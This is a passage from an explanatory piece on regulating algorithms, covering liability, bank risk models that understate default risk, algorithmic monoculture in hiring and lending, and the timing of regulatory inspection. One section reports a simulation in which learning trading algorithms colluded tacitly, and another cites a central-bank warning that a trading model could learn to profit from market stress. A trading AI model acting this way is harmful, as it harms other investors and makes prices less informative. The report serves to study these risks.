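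The lawsuit, filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, has moved slowly. The remaining claims concern a promise in UnitedHealth's policies that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that nH Predict is inaccurate. UnitedHealth wanted the exchange of evidence to begin with whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, but a judge refused in September 2025.

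On 9 March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The company needed an extra month, which its lawyers blamed on the volume of data and records "going back nearly nine years" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*). The court then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

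The plaintiffs also want to recover part of the premiums that members paid. In August, they opposed UnitedHealth's request to add a "filed-rate" defence, which limits courts' power to second-guess prices filed with a regulator. They argue in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company could have raised this defence months earlier. By late September, nearly three years after the case began, no court had decided whether UnitedHealth's denials were unlawful. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

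### Losses larger than a firm can pay

Courts can make a firm pay for harm to others, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a firm with 100 in assets can earn 5 from an algorithm that has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Society's expected loss is 1% of 1,000, or 10, which is more than the algorithm earns. The firm can lose only its 100, so its expected loss is 1, and it still expects to profit from using the algorithm.

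Now suppose that a safeguard costing 2 would reduce the chance of the accident to 0.1%:

| Choice | Firm's expected result | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use the algorithm | 0 | 0 |
| Use it without the safeguard | 5 − 1 = +4 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Use it with the safeguard | 5 − 2 − 0.1 = +2.9 | 5 − 2 − 1 = +2 |

Society would gain if the firm used the algorithm with the safeguard, but the firm does better without it. A larger fine would not change this, because the firm has only 100 to lose. A firm with more than about 222 in assets would choose the safeguard, since the lower risk to its own money would be worth more than the safeguard's cost of 2. Limited liability is therefore a bigger problem when small firms can cause very large harms than when the harm is the loss on a single loan.

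### Disagreement about the size of the harm

The firm in this example knows the odds, but developers of new systems often do not. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer and a regulator who are both uncertain about an algorithm's social cost, but the developer is more optimistic. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone at once or first test it on a limited number of users.

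Suppose each user gains 10 from an algorithm and would pay that much for it, but each user's use causes an expected harm of 0.02 to every person in a population of 1,000. The total expected harm is 20 per user, so the regulator would not release the algorithm. A developer that suffers none of this harm would release it because users would pay for it.

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that full liability, where the developer pays for all the damage, produces the best result for society when the developer and regulator agree about the risks. Under full liability, a developer that shared the regulator's estimate would expect to pay 20 per user and would keep the algorithm off the market. But if it thinks the harm per person is only 0.005, it expects to pay 5 and releases the algorithm. An honest firm with plenty of money can take too much risk simply because it is too optimistic.

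The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This works if the regulator knows what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer expects good test results and wants to test on too many people. The tax has to correct for that optimism, so a developer could reduce its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is.

Testing has its own costs, since even a trial can harm outsiders. In the model, the chance that a test on m people produces useful information is

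(m / κ)^α

where κ (kappa) is the number of people needed to be certain of learning something, and α is between 0 and 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a test on 400 people has a 20% chance of success and a test on 2,500 has a 50% chance. The first few hundred users therefore provide a good deal of the information, while the expected harm keeps rising in proportion to the number of users.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that when the risks are uncertain enough, the regulator should limit the size of the first test and then use the results to approve or forbid a wider release. When the expected harm is low, it should allow full release immediately. This policy gives the best result in their model without requiring the regulator to know what the developer believes. It still works when the developer's liability cannot exceed its sales revenue, whereas liability alone fails under that limit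 even if the regulator and developer agree about the risks.

Their conclusion depends on the details of the model. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best result if tests were cheap. The 2026 version also measures welfare by the regulator's own beliefs, so if an overly pessimistic regulator blocked useful algorithms, this would count as a success in the model. Some harms may also appear too slowly for a trial to detect. A lender that tests a credit model for three months will learn little about defaults over two years.

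### Weak rules for downstream firms

When one firm develops a model and another adapts it for a particular use, a regulator also has to decide which firm to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule on only the firm that adapts the model can make the product less safe.

In their simplest model, a developer brings the product to a safety level a, and a downstream firm then raises it to b. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. If revenue equals b and the firms split it equally, their profits are

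developer: b/2 − a²

downstream firm: b/2 − (b − a)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as a firm does more of it. With no regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, bringing it to 0.50. The developer adds its 0.25 because the downstream firm would add only 0.25 even if the developer did nothing, leaving both firms with a less valuable product.

Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the downstream firm must make up the difference and can still earn a tiny profit. The downstream firm does just enough to comply, so final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

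| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the downstream firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimums of 0.50 for the developer and 1 for the downstream firm | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall in this example is small, but with an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both firms some of the revenue, some weak minimum reduces safety. A minimum above the unregulated level of 0.50 cannot reduce safety in this way, though if it is too strict, the firms may abandon the product.

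When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both firms, safety doubles and both firms earn more. They could not reach this result by informal agreement, because once the developer had invested 0.50, the downstream firm would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.50 it had promised. The developer would foresee this and invest less. A binding rule solves this problem, which may help explain why some firms ask for regulation.

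The result shows how rules might fail, but it is not evidence that any particular rule has failed. The model assumes that customers can recognise safety and will pay for it, and that firms always comply. Some laws do focus mainly on the downstream firm, including US fair-lending statutes and New York City's hiring law. But the New York law sets no minimum standard, so the model does not apply to it directly.

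### Reputation, insurance and liability

Firms often have reasons of their own to prevent harm, since customers will pay less for a product they expect to hurt them. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a user who values a product at 10 but expects it to cause harm worth 4 will pay at most 6, so making the product safer can raise its price. But if users don't notice the harm, the developer can still charge 10. Patients who get a low score from a hospital's software are in an even weaker position, because they neither choose the product nor pay its developer.

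A good reputation can also make up for limited liability. If an accident would cost the firm in the earlier example its 100 in assets and future profits worth 200, the firm would have 300 to lose and would pay for the safeguard. The developer of the health-care tool may have had a similar motive when it helped correct its model without a court order. But it acted only after researchers found the bias, and reputation does little to prevent harm that nobody can trace to a firm.

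There is some evidence that firms take precautions before any harm occurs. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave only a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model, under its Project Glasswing program, to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues note that when they first presented their paper, many people thought such voluntary restraint was implausible. In their model, a developer that would suffer from the harm sometimes tests voluntarily, but it may still test on more people, or release more widely, than a regulator would want. One company's decision about a general-purpose model is also little evidence of how lenders, insurers or vendors of hiring software behave.

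Insurance could work well in principle. An insurer covering the whole loss of 1,000 would have to charge at least 10 without the safeguard but only 1 with it, so an insured firm would save money by spending 2 on the safeguard, provided the insurer checked that it was in place. But a firm with only 100 at stake has little reason to buy such a policy unless the law requires it. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, major insurers have also recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. Lack of cover gives a rich firm more reason to be careful, because it must pay for any harm itself, but a firm with few assets does not have that incentive.

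The case for relying on liability is strongest where developers know more than regulators about the risks, the two sides largely agree about them, and courts can trace harm to a firm that can pay. UnitedHealth can pay, but its patients have spent almost three years trying to establish what role the algorithm played in their care.

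## Systemic risk: bank models and shared algorithms

Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide and damage the whole financial system. It can arise when many firms make the same reasonable decision at once, in which case no single firm is to blame.

In a simple example, ten banks each hold bonds worth 100. Each follows a risk model that requires it to sell bonds worth 20 when markets become volatile, and each bank's sale pushes the price down by 0.5%. A bank that sells loses 0.4 on the bonds it keeps, which it may accept in exchange for a safer portfolio. The other nine banks lose 4.5 in total, but the seller does not take that loss into account. If all ten sell, the price falls by about 5%, which may trigger another round of sales.

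Banks also gain from holding less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that earns 1 on loans of 100 and has 8 of capital gives its shareholders a return of 12.5%. If it replaces half of that capital with deposits costing 3%, its profit falls to 0.88, but the return on the remaining capital rises to 22%. A loss of 5, which the bank would have survived before, would now make it insolvent.

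Shareholders would lose only 4 of that 5, and others would bear the rest. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, explain that deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue encourage banks to borrow more and take more risk than is good for society. Regulators therefore require banks to hold a minimum level of capital. Banks' responses to these rules provide the strongest evidence that firms adapt their models to suit themselves.

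### How a default estimate sets required capital

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from around the world, agreed its first capital standard in 1988. Each type of asset had a fixed risk weight, and banks needed capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so every 100 lent required 8 of capital. This gave banks a reason to prefer riskier companies, since loans to them paid more interest but required no more capital.

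The next standard, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007 and let banks use their own models. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and the regulators' formula turns this estimate into a risk weight. At a default probability of 0.38%, the weight is about 65%, and a loan of 100 requires 5.2 of capital. At 0.54%, the weight is 76%, and the requirement is 6.1. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital on loans to them.

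A bank wants an accurate estimate when it sets the interest rate on a loan, but a low one when it calculates its required capital.

### Default estimates at German banks

Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied adopted the model-based approach, because it was expensive to set up. These were the largest banks, and they made about half of the loans in the data.

Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. Until a portfolio was approved, the bank reported default estimates for it, but these estimates did not affect the bank's capital. The researchers could therefore find companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital. Both banks were estimating the company's chance of defaulting within a year.

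For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical loan, this reduced required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The lower estimates were also wrong. Between 2008 and 2012, they averaged 1.8%, while the actual default rate on those loans ranged from 2.1% to 3.0% a year. Estimates that did not affect capital averaged 2.6%, and actual defaults on those loans ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%. Behn and colleagues calculated how much capital the banks would have needed if they had used actual default rates:

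| Bank's estimate of default | Actual defaults relative to estimate | Required capital per 100 lent | Required capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 |

The errors were proportionally largest where they saved the most capital. Across the unsecured part of these loans, the shortfall was €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital the banks were required to hold. This is a rough calculation over a period that includes a severe recession. But the estimates were too low in every year, including during the recovery.

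Banks with less capital also reported lower risk estimates for the same company. Banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on the loans whose estimates affected capital, compared with 7.9% on the others. This suggests they knew the supposedly safer loans were riskier, but the researchers could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample.

A more innocent explanation is that companies borrow from whichever bank has the most optimistic model. Even if every bank's errors averaged zero, the risk estimates on the loans it made would then tend to be too low. Behn and colleagues neither rule this out nor accuse the banks of fraud. When existing loans moved to the new system, they found no sudden drop in estimates, which supervisors would easily have noticed. The underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it.

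The rules also affected lending. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, default estimates rose, so the same banks needed more capital, and they cut lending more than the others did. Raising default estimates in a recession is sensible for each bank, but if the largest lenders all do it at once, companies lose access to credit when they most need it.

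### Different banks' estimates for the same loan

In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied US banks' default estimates for large loans that several banks had funded jointly. Fifteen banks reported estimates for some of 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013, and the researchers compared each estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

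One bank's risk estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. On average, a capital ratio one percentage point lower went with a risk estimate 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital could reach one percentage point. Even a smaller gap matters, because cutting an estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the capital needed for a typical loan of 100 from about 7.2 to 6.0.

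Plosser and Santos found that a bank's estimates of its borrowers' risk fell when its capital did. They compared each bank with itself over time because banks that tolerate more risk might both hold less capital and judge borrowers more favorably. The link was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less, and for loans that made up a large part of the bank's portfolio. Estimates from banks with little capital explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, as one would expect if the banks had left relevant information out of their reports.

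The study compares banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so it cannot show which estimates were right. Some banks were still testing their models and did not yet use them to set capital, although they already had reason to prefer methods that would give favorable results later.

Plosser and Santos found a stronger effect for riskier borrowers in the American data, while Behn and colleagues found a stronger effect for safer borrowers in the German data. Both explained their result by the shape of the capital formula. Part of the difference arises because one study measured the gap in percentage points and the other mostly in proportions. Still, because the formula's shape can be used to explain either pattern, it is weaker evidence of motive than the link with low capital, which both studies found.

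### Losses above the reported trading risk

Banks also use models to measure the risk of the securities they trade. The usual measure is value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Under the rules of the time, banks had to hold capital of at least three times this figure, calculated over ten days. If losses exceeded the daily figure too often in a year, the multiplier could rise to four.

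Suppose a bank's true ten-day figure is 100, so it needs capital of 300. If it reports 80, it needs only 240. Even if it later faces the highest multiplier, it will need 320, just 20 more than if it had reported 100, and by then it may find it easier to raise the money.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. With 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model should produce an average of 0.63 breaches, meaning days when losses exceed the reported figure. The actual average was 0.54, but this hides a large change over time:

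| Period | Average breaches per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

Falling markets caused many of the breaches during the financial crisis. But a bank whose capital dropped by one standard deviation had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, after the researchers adjusted for differences between banks and conditions affecting all of them. A bank could have little capital and a risky portfolio without having extra breaches, as long as it reported the risk accurately.

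The penalty rules provided another test. A fifth breach in a year brought a bank extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank just below this threshold therefore had a stronger reason to report cautiously than one just above it, which had already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Banks with a fifth breach might also have had worse models, but Begley and colleagues argue that model quality is unlikely to change sharply at that point.

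The link between low capital and breaches was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress. Regulators therefore got the least reliable reports when they most needed to know how much risk banks were taking.

### Limits on internal models

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed changes to Basel III that let banks keep using their own models but raised the minimum default estimate and tightened the rules for calculating it. An "output floor" also stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If every loan had a standard weight of 100%, a bank would need at least 5.8 of capital per 100 lent, however low its estimates, compared with the 1.9 required for the safest group of German loans.

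A floor limits what banks can gain from optimistic models, but once a bank has reached the floor, choosing a safer borrower no longer reduces its required capital. The bank again has a reason to prefer riskier borrowers who pay more, which is a problem internal models were supposed to solve.

Supervisors have also examined the models more closely. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of them that involved about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors write the models would solve the problem, because banks would adjust their lending to whatever formula set their capital requirements. They suggest that simpler rules might work better.

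The reforms took years to reach national law, and bank lobby groups opposed them. On 19 March 2026, the US federal banking agencies proposed new changes to capital requirements for banks of all sizes, according to a law firm's article on a Columbia Law School blog.

### Three lenders and one model

Each German bank had its own models, and the models' errors mattered because they were all in the same direction. Firms that buy the same model from a vendor can make the same errors even if they have no reason to distort anything. Researchers call this reliance on a shared model algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all grow the same crop and can lose it to a single disease.

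Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject a creditworthy applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they share one model and approval threshold, the chance is 10%.

| Out of 1,000 creditworthy applicants | Independent errors | One common model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by any given lender | 100 | 100 |
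| Approved by all three | 729 | 900 |
| Approved by one or two | 270 | 0 |
| Rejected by all three | 1 | 100 |

Each lender is equally accurate in both cases, so an examiner inspecting them one at a time would see no difference. A lender has little reason to avoid the common model, which may well be cheaper than building its own. Real lenders fall between the two cases, since even separate models often rely on the same credit files.

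*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel et al., 2022) measures this overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. In the example, the ratio is 10% / 0.1%, or 100.

They then trained groups of models on public datasets, including German credit records and US census data. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, although their overall error rates were nearly identical. In tests with images of faces, however, models that adapted one large pre-trained system surprisingly had less overlap in their errors than models trained from scratch. Sharing a component therefore does not always increase this overlap.

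### One vendor's models at 156 employers

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games designed by the vendor pymetrics, whose models used the results to recommend whom to consider. Employers usually rejected anyone the models did not recommend.

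The models rejected about 42% of applications on average. If they had rejected 42% of the applications for every position independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all of them, but 10% were. Among people who applied to ten, the expected share was less than 0.02% and the actual share was 4%. The researchers used each position's own rejection rate in their comparison and also found significantly more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

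One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so a person who applied to several employers within that period was judged on much the same data each time, often without a chance to do better. In a few cases, different employers used an identical model.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as expected by chance. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor, because the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so separate human recruiters would also repeatedly reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predicted job performance, so their results don't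 show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But applicants who chose among jobs similar to those they had actually sought would need to apply to 25 positions to have less than a 0.1% chance of failing all of them. If the models' decisions were independent, 10 would be enough.

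Pooling the results hid racial disparities as well. Across all positions, Black applicants passed at about 90% of the White applicants' rate, above the 80% guideline. But 10.6% of individual positions had a substantial and statistically significant disparity against Black applicants. New York City's audit law allows the same kind of pooling.

### Language models choosing between applicants

Employers increasingly use large language models to read applications, and a few companies supply most of these models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models by asking them to choose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. It tested each model before and after post-training, the stage at which developers turn a system that predicts text into a useful assistant.

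After post-training, the models were better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience matched the job. Their decisions also became more alike, and the share of candidates whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. This share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age. Most of this inequality came from age, because eight models became less favorable to older candidates.

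An employer would therefore want some of the extra agreement, since better models should more often reject the same weak candidates. The shared bias against older people is harder to defend. These results come from a simulation with fairly small, freely available models, so they don't show how often real employers reject people this way.

### When sharing changes who is excluded

The example of the three lenders assumes that each approves everyone above a fixed threshold. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that hiring often works differently. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill them all, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. An applicant who narrowly misses one job may be first in line for the next, because the person who beat them is no longer available.

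This is a strong objection to the claim that shared hiring algorithms must leave more people unemployed. It also weakens the case against pymetrics, since passing a screen does little for someone who still doesn't get a job. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and fix, because regulators have only one system to examine.

The objection is much weaker in lending, because a lender does not have a fixed number of loans to hand out and can refuse everyone it expects to lose money on. Hedden and Raghavan themselves accept that with fixed thresholds, more people are accepted by at least one decision-maker if the algorithms differ.

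### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Sharing an algorithm can also harm the firms that use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that two employers can each have good reason to adopt the same algorithm because it is more accurate than their own recruiters, yet both end up with worse hires than if they had kept those recruiters.

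In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, and a coin toss decides which firm goes first. One candidate is worth 100 to either firm, and the others are worth nothing. Each firm's recruiters rank the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, ranking her first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%.

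If both firms use recruiters, the firm that goes first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's recruiters rank her above the remaining candidate 70% of the time, so one of the firms hires her in 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of cases. If both firms use the algorithm, they share a single ranking, so one of them hires her only when that ranking places her in the top two, which happens 85% of the time.

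| Expected value of a firm's hire | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 44.00 | 42.25 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.50 | 42.50 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 42.50, when they could have had 44. This happens even without an unexpected shock.

The loss in this example is small, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. Firms could also combine several algorithms into one. Hedden and Raghavan show that this can do at least as well as using the algorithms separately, but they are unsure whether it is practical, since competing vendors would have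 to cooperate.

### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

In financial markets, algorithms can also affect one another through prices. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at 100 is really worth 110, and that every 50 shares they buy raise the price by 1. If each buys 125 shares, the price reaches 105 and each makes a profit of 625. If each buys 175, the price reaches 107 and each makes only 525. But a trader who buys 175 while the other buys 125 makes 700, so competition should push both towards the larger amount. If both buy only 125, they earn more, and other investors learn less from the price about what the share is worth.

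In a 2025 working paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which informed traders used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition, although they did not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude.

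The algorithms came to collude in two ways. In some markets, they learned to trade cautiously but to respond aggressively when the price suggested that a rival had stopped trading cautiously, which made deviating unprofitable. In markets with more random trading, they colluded because they learned badly. An algorithm that lost money on a large trade through bad luck would stop making large trades, and so never discover that they were usually profitable.

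These results come from a simulation and do not show that real trading firms' algorithms collude. If they did, the firms would profit while other investors faced less informative prices. Regulators would also struggle to prove a conventional conspiracy, because the firms would have made no agreement.

### Warnings from financial authorities

Official bodies have mostly described what could go wrong. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wide use of similar AI models could lead firms to take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely.

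The International Monetary Fund had taken a more mixed view in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024. It thought AI could improve risk management and make markets more efficient, but could also make them faster and harder to monitor under stress.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the world's largest economies, was concerned about firms relying on a few technology suppliers and behaving similarly in markets. In October 2025, it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring these risks and lacked consistent data on which firms used AI, what they used it for and who supplied it.

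## How regulators can check a model before and after deployment

A regulator overseeing a lender's algorithm can restrict the data before the lender builds the model, inspect the finished model, or wait to see how borrowers fare. Gillis and colleagues, in their chapter on regulating algorithms, argue that automation makes the second option much more practical. Nobody can fully specify in advance how a loan officer will judge applications, but a lender can run a model on as many test cases as it likes before any real customer applies.

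### Rules for each stage of a model's life

Some rules apply before training and limit what a developer may build or which data it may use. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, for example, bans certain kinds of social scoring. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A regulator can write rules like these without seeing any data.

Rules can cover both the developer's training data and its model. Article 10 of the Act requires relevant and representative data for high-risk systems, and Article 9 requires the developer to manage foreseeable risks. A bank regulator could similarly require a lending model to perform acceptably in a simulated recession before the lender uses it.

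After deployment, rules can cover a system's results. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the accidents its self-driving cars cause, even if the firm was careful. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep monitoring high-risk systems once customers are using them.

Results depend on more than the model. Two lenders with identical models can have very different default rates if one of them lends in a town whose main factory closes. A regulator that sets rules about results will therefore punish some firms for bad luck. If it sets the rules before training instead, it cannot use anything learned later from the data. Rules about the finished model avoid both problems, provided the regulator has the resources to inspect the model and can understand it.

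Rules also differ in how much they require. Some ban a specific practice, such as using race as an input. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish an audit but sets no minimum result.

The stages before and after deployment can overlap. A developer may try a model on a few hundred customers, revise it and try again, which makes it hard to say when deployment began.

### When to check compliance

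A regulator can check whether a developer followed a rule long after the stage the rule governs. Suppose the law forbids lenders to train models on applicants' race. The regulator could review a lender's plans before licensing it to start work, or review its records before the model goes live. It could also wait, and examine how the lender trained the model only if approval rates later differ sharply by race.

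Checks before deployment make sense when the data are dangerous to hold, as with fingerprints or face scans, or when an accident would do great damage. Gillis and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal to license the developers of AI for fields such as air travel and power generation. Checks after deployment save money because the regulator examines only the firms whose results look suspicious, but by then the model has harmed some people.

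The EU AI Act allows checks both before and after deployment. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its outside certifier can check how the developer met the rules on training data. Article 79 also lets national authorities evaluate a system already in use if they think it poses a risk. An authority could therefore enforce a training rule years after training ended.

Disparate-impact law also provides a check after deployment. If a screening tool's actual results show a disparity, a court will ask why the employer chose it.

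Early checks can also fail, as they did with the German banks' risk models, which underestimated defaults even though supervisors had approved them.

### One lender under different rules

Gillis and colleagues compare these approaches using the example of a lender that prefers a risky lending policy in all conditions, while its regulator prefers that policy only in good times. The full example adds a third policy, which makes needlessly imprecise decisions and suits nobody, and the outcome that the regulator can observe afterwards:

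| Policy | Lender's profit, good times | Lender's profit, bad times | Regulator's payoff, good times | Regulator's payoff, bad times | Outcome, good times | Outcome, bad times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 | Great | Bad |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Good | Good |
| Imprecise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Bad | Bad |

As before, the lender's data indicate a two-thirds chance of good times in three cases out of four, and that bad times are certain in the rest. Without a rule, the lender's average profit is 4 and the regulator's average payoff is 2.

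If the regulator bans the risky policy in advance, the lender always chooses the conservative one. The regulator still gets 2, because the lending lost in good times offsets the harm prevented in bad times. The lender's average profit falls to 2.5.

Suppose the regulator instead punishes every bad outcome so harshly that the lender ends up with −6. When good times are likely, the lender compares

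risky: 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × (−6) = 2

conservative: 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3

The developer chooses the conservative policy even when the regulator would like it to take the risk, so the penalty has the same effect as the ban.

A milder penalty works better. If a bad outcome costs the lender only its profit, leaving it with 0, the risky policy is worth 4 to the lender when good times are likely and 0 when bad times are certain, while the conservative policy is worth 3 and 1 in the same cases. The lender therefore makes the choice the regulator wants in both cases, and the regulator's average payoff rises to 2.75. Any penalty that leaves the lender with more than −3 but less than 1 would have the same effect.

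Gillis and colleagues warn that this solution can fail if bad times are not certain. Suppose good times still have a 40% chance when the data look bad. The regulator prefers the conservative policy, which gives it an expected payoff of 2, compared with 1.4 from the risky one. But under the milder penalty, the lender expects 2.4 from the risky policy and 2.2 from the conservative one, so it chooses the risky policy. A somewhat heavier penalty would deter the lender, but limited liability may prevent the regulator from collecting it.

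The regulator could also inspect the model and training data before deployment, at a cost c. It would then allow the risky policy if the data suggested good times and require the conservative one otherwise. This gives the regulator a payoff of 2.75 − c, which is better than a ban or no rule if c is below 0.75.

The regulator can apply the same standard at lower cost by inspecting only after a bad outcome. A lender that had good reason to expect good times keeps its profit, while one that knew bad times were coming gets a payoff of −6. The threat of this loss is enough to make the lender comply. Bad outcomes then occur only when good times looked likely but did not arrive, which happens 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 of the time, so the regulator's payoff is 2.75 − c/4, where c is the cost of an inspection.

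| Approach | Lender's average profit | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 2 |
| Ban on the risky policy | 2.5 | 2 |
| Harsh penalty for bad outcomes | 2.5 | 2 |
| Milder penalty for bad outcomes | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Inspection before deployment | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

If an inspection costs 0.4, the regulator gets 2.35 by always inspecting in advance and 2.65 by waiting. With the milder penalty, the regulator gets slightly more than either, but the lender loses 0.5 on average because it can still be penalized for bad luck.

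The example leaves out a drawback of waiting for a bad outcome before inspecting. By then, the regulator expects to find that the lender obeyed the rule, so it has little reason to pay for the inspection. If lenders expected it not to inspect, they would stop obeying. Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator inspects as promised.

A late inspection also needs a trigger that the regulator can observe. Wrongful refusals, unlike defaults, do not appear in a bank's accounts, so a regulator worried about them may have to inspect earlier or rely on differences in approval rates.

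Rules about results can be enough when future applicants closely resemble those in the training data and the regulator can collect large penalties. Bans make more sense when inspection is expensive, or when the regulator objects to an input itself, for example because it invades people's privacy.

### Models too complex to read

In the lender example, an inspector can always tell which policy the lender chose. But a regulator may have to rely on an explainer when a real model combines hundreds of variables or when a firm refuses to reveal its model in full.

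An explainer's usefulness to a regulator depends heavily on which differences between policies it shows. Suppose an explainer can only sort the lender's three policies into two groups. If it sorts them by overall behaviour, it may put the risky and conservative policies together because both differ more from the imprecise one. The regulator then couldn't tell the risky policy from the conservative one. An explainer that separated the risky policy from the other two would give the regulator all the information it needed.

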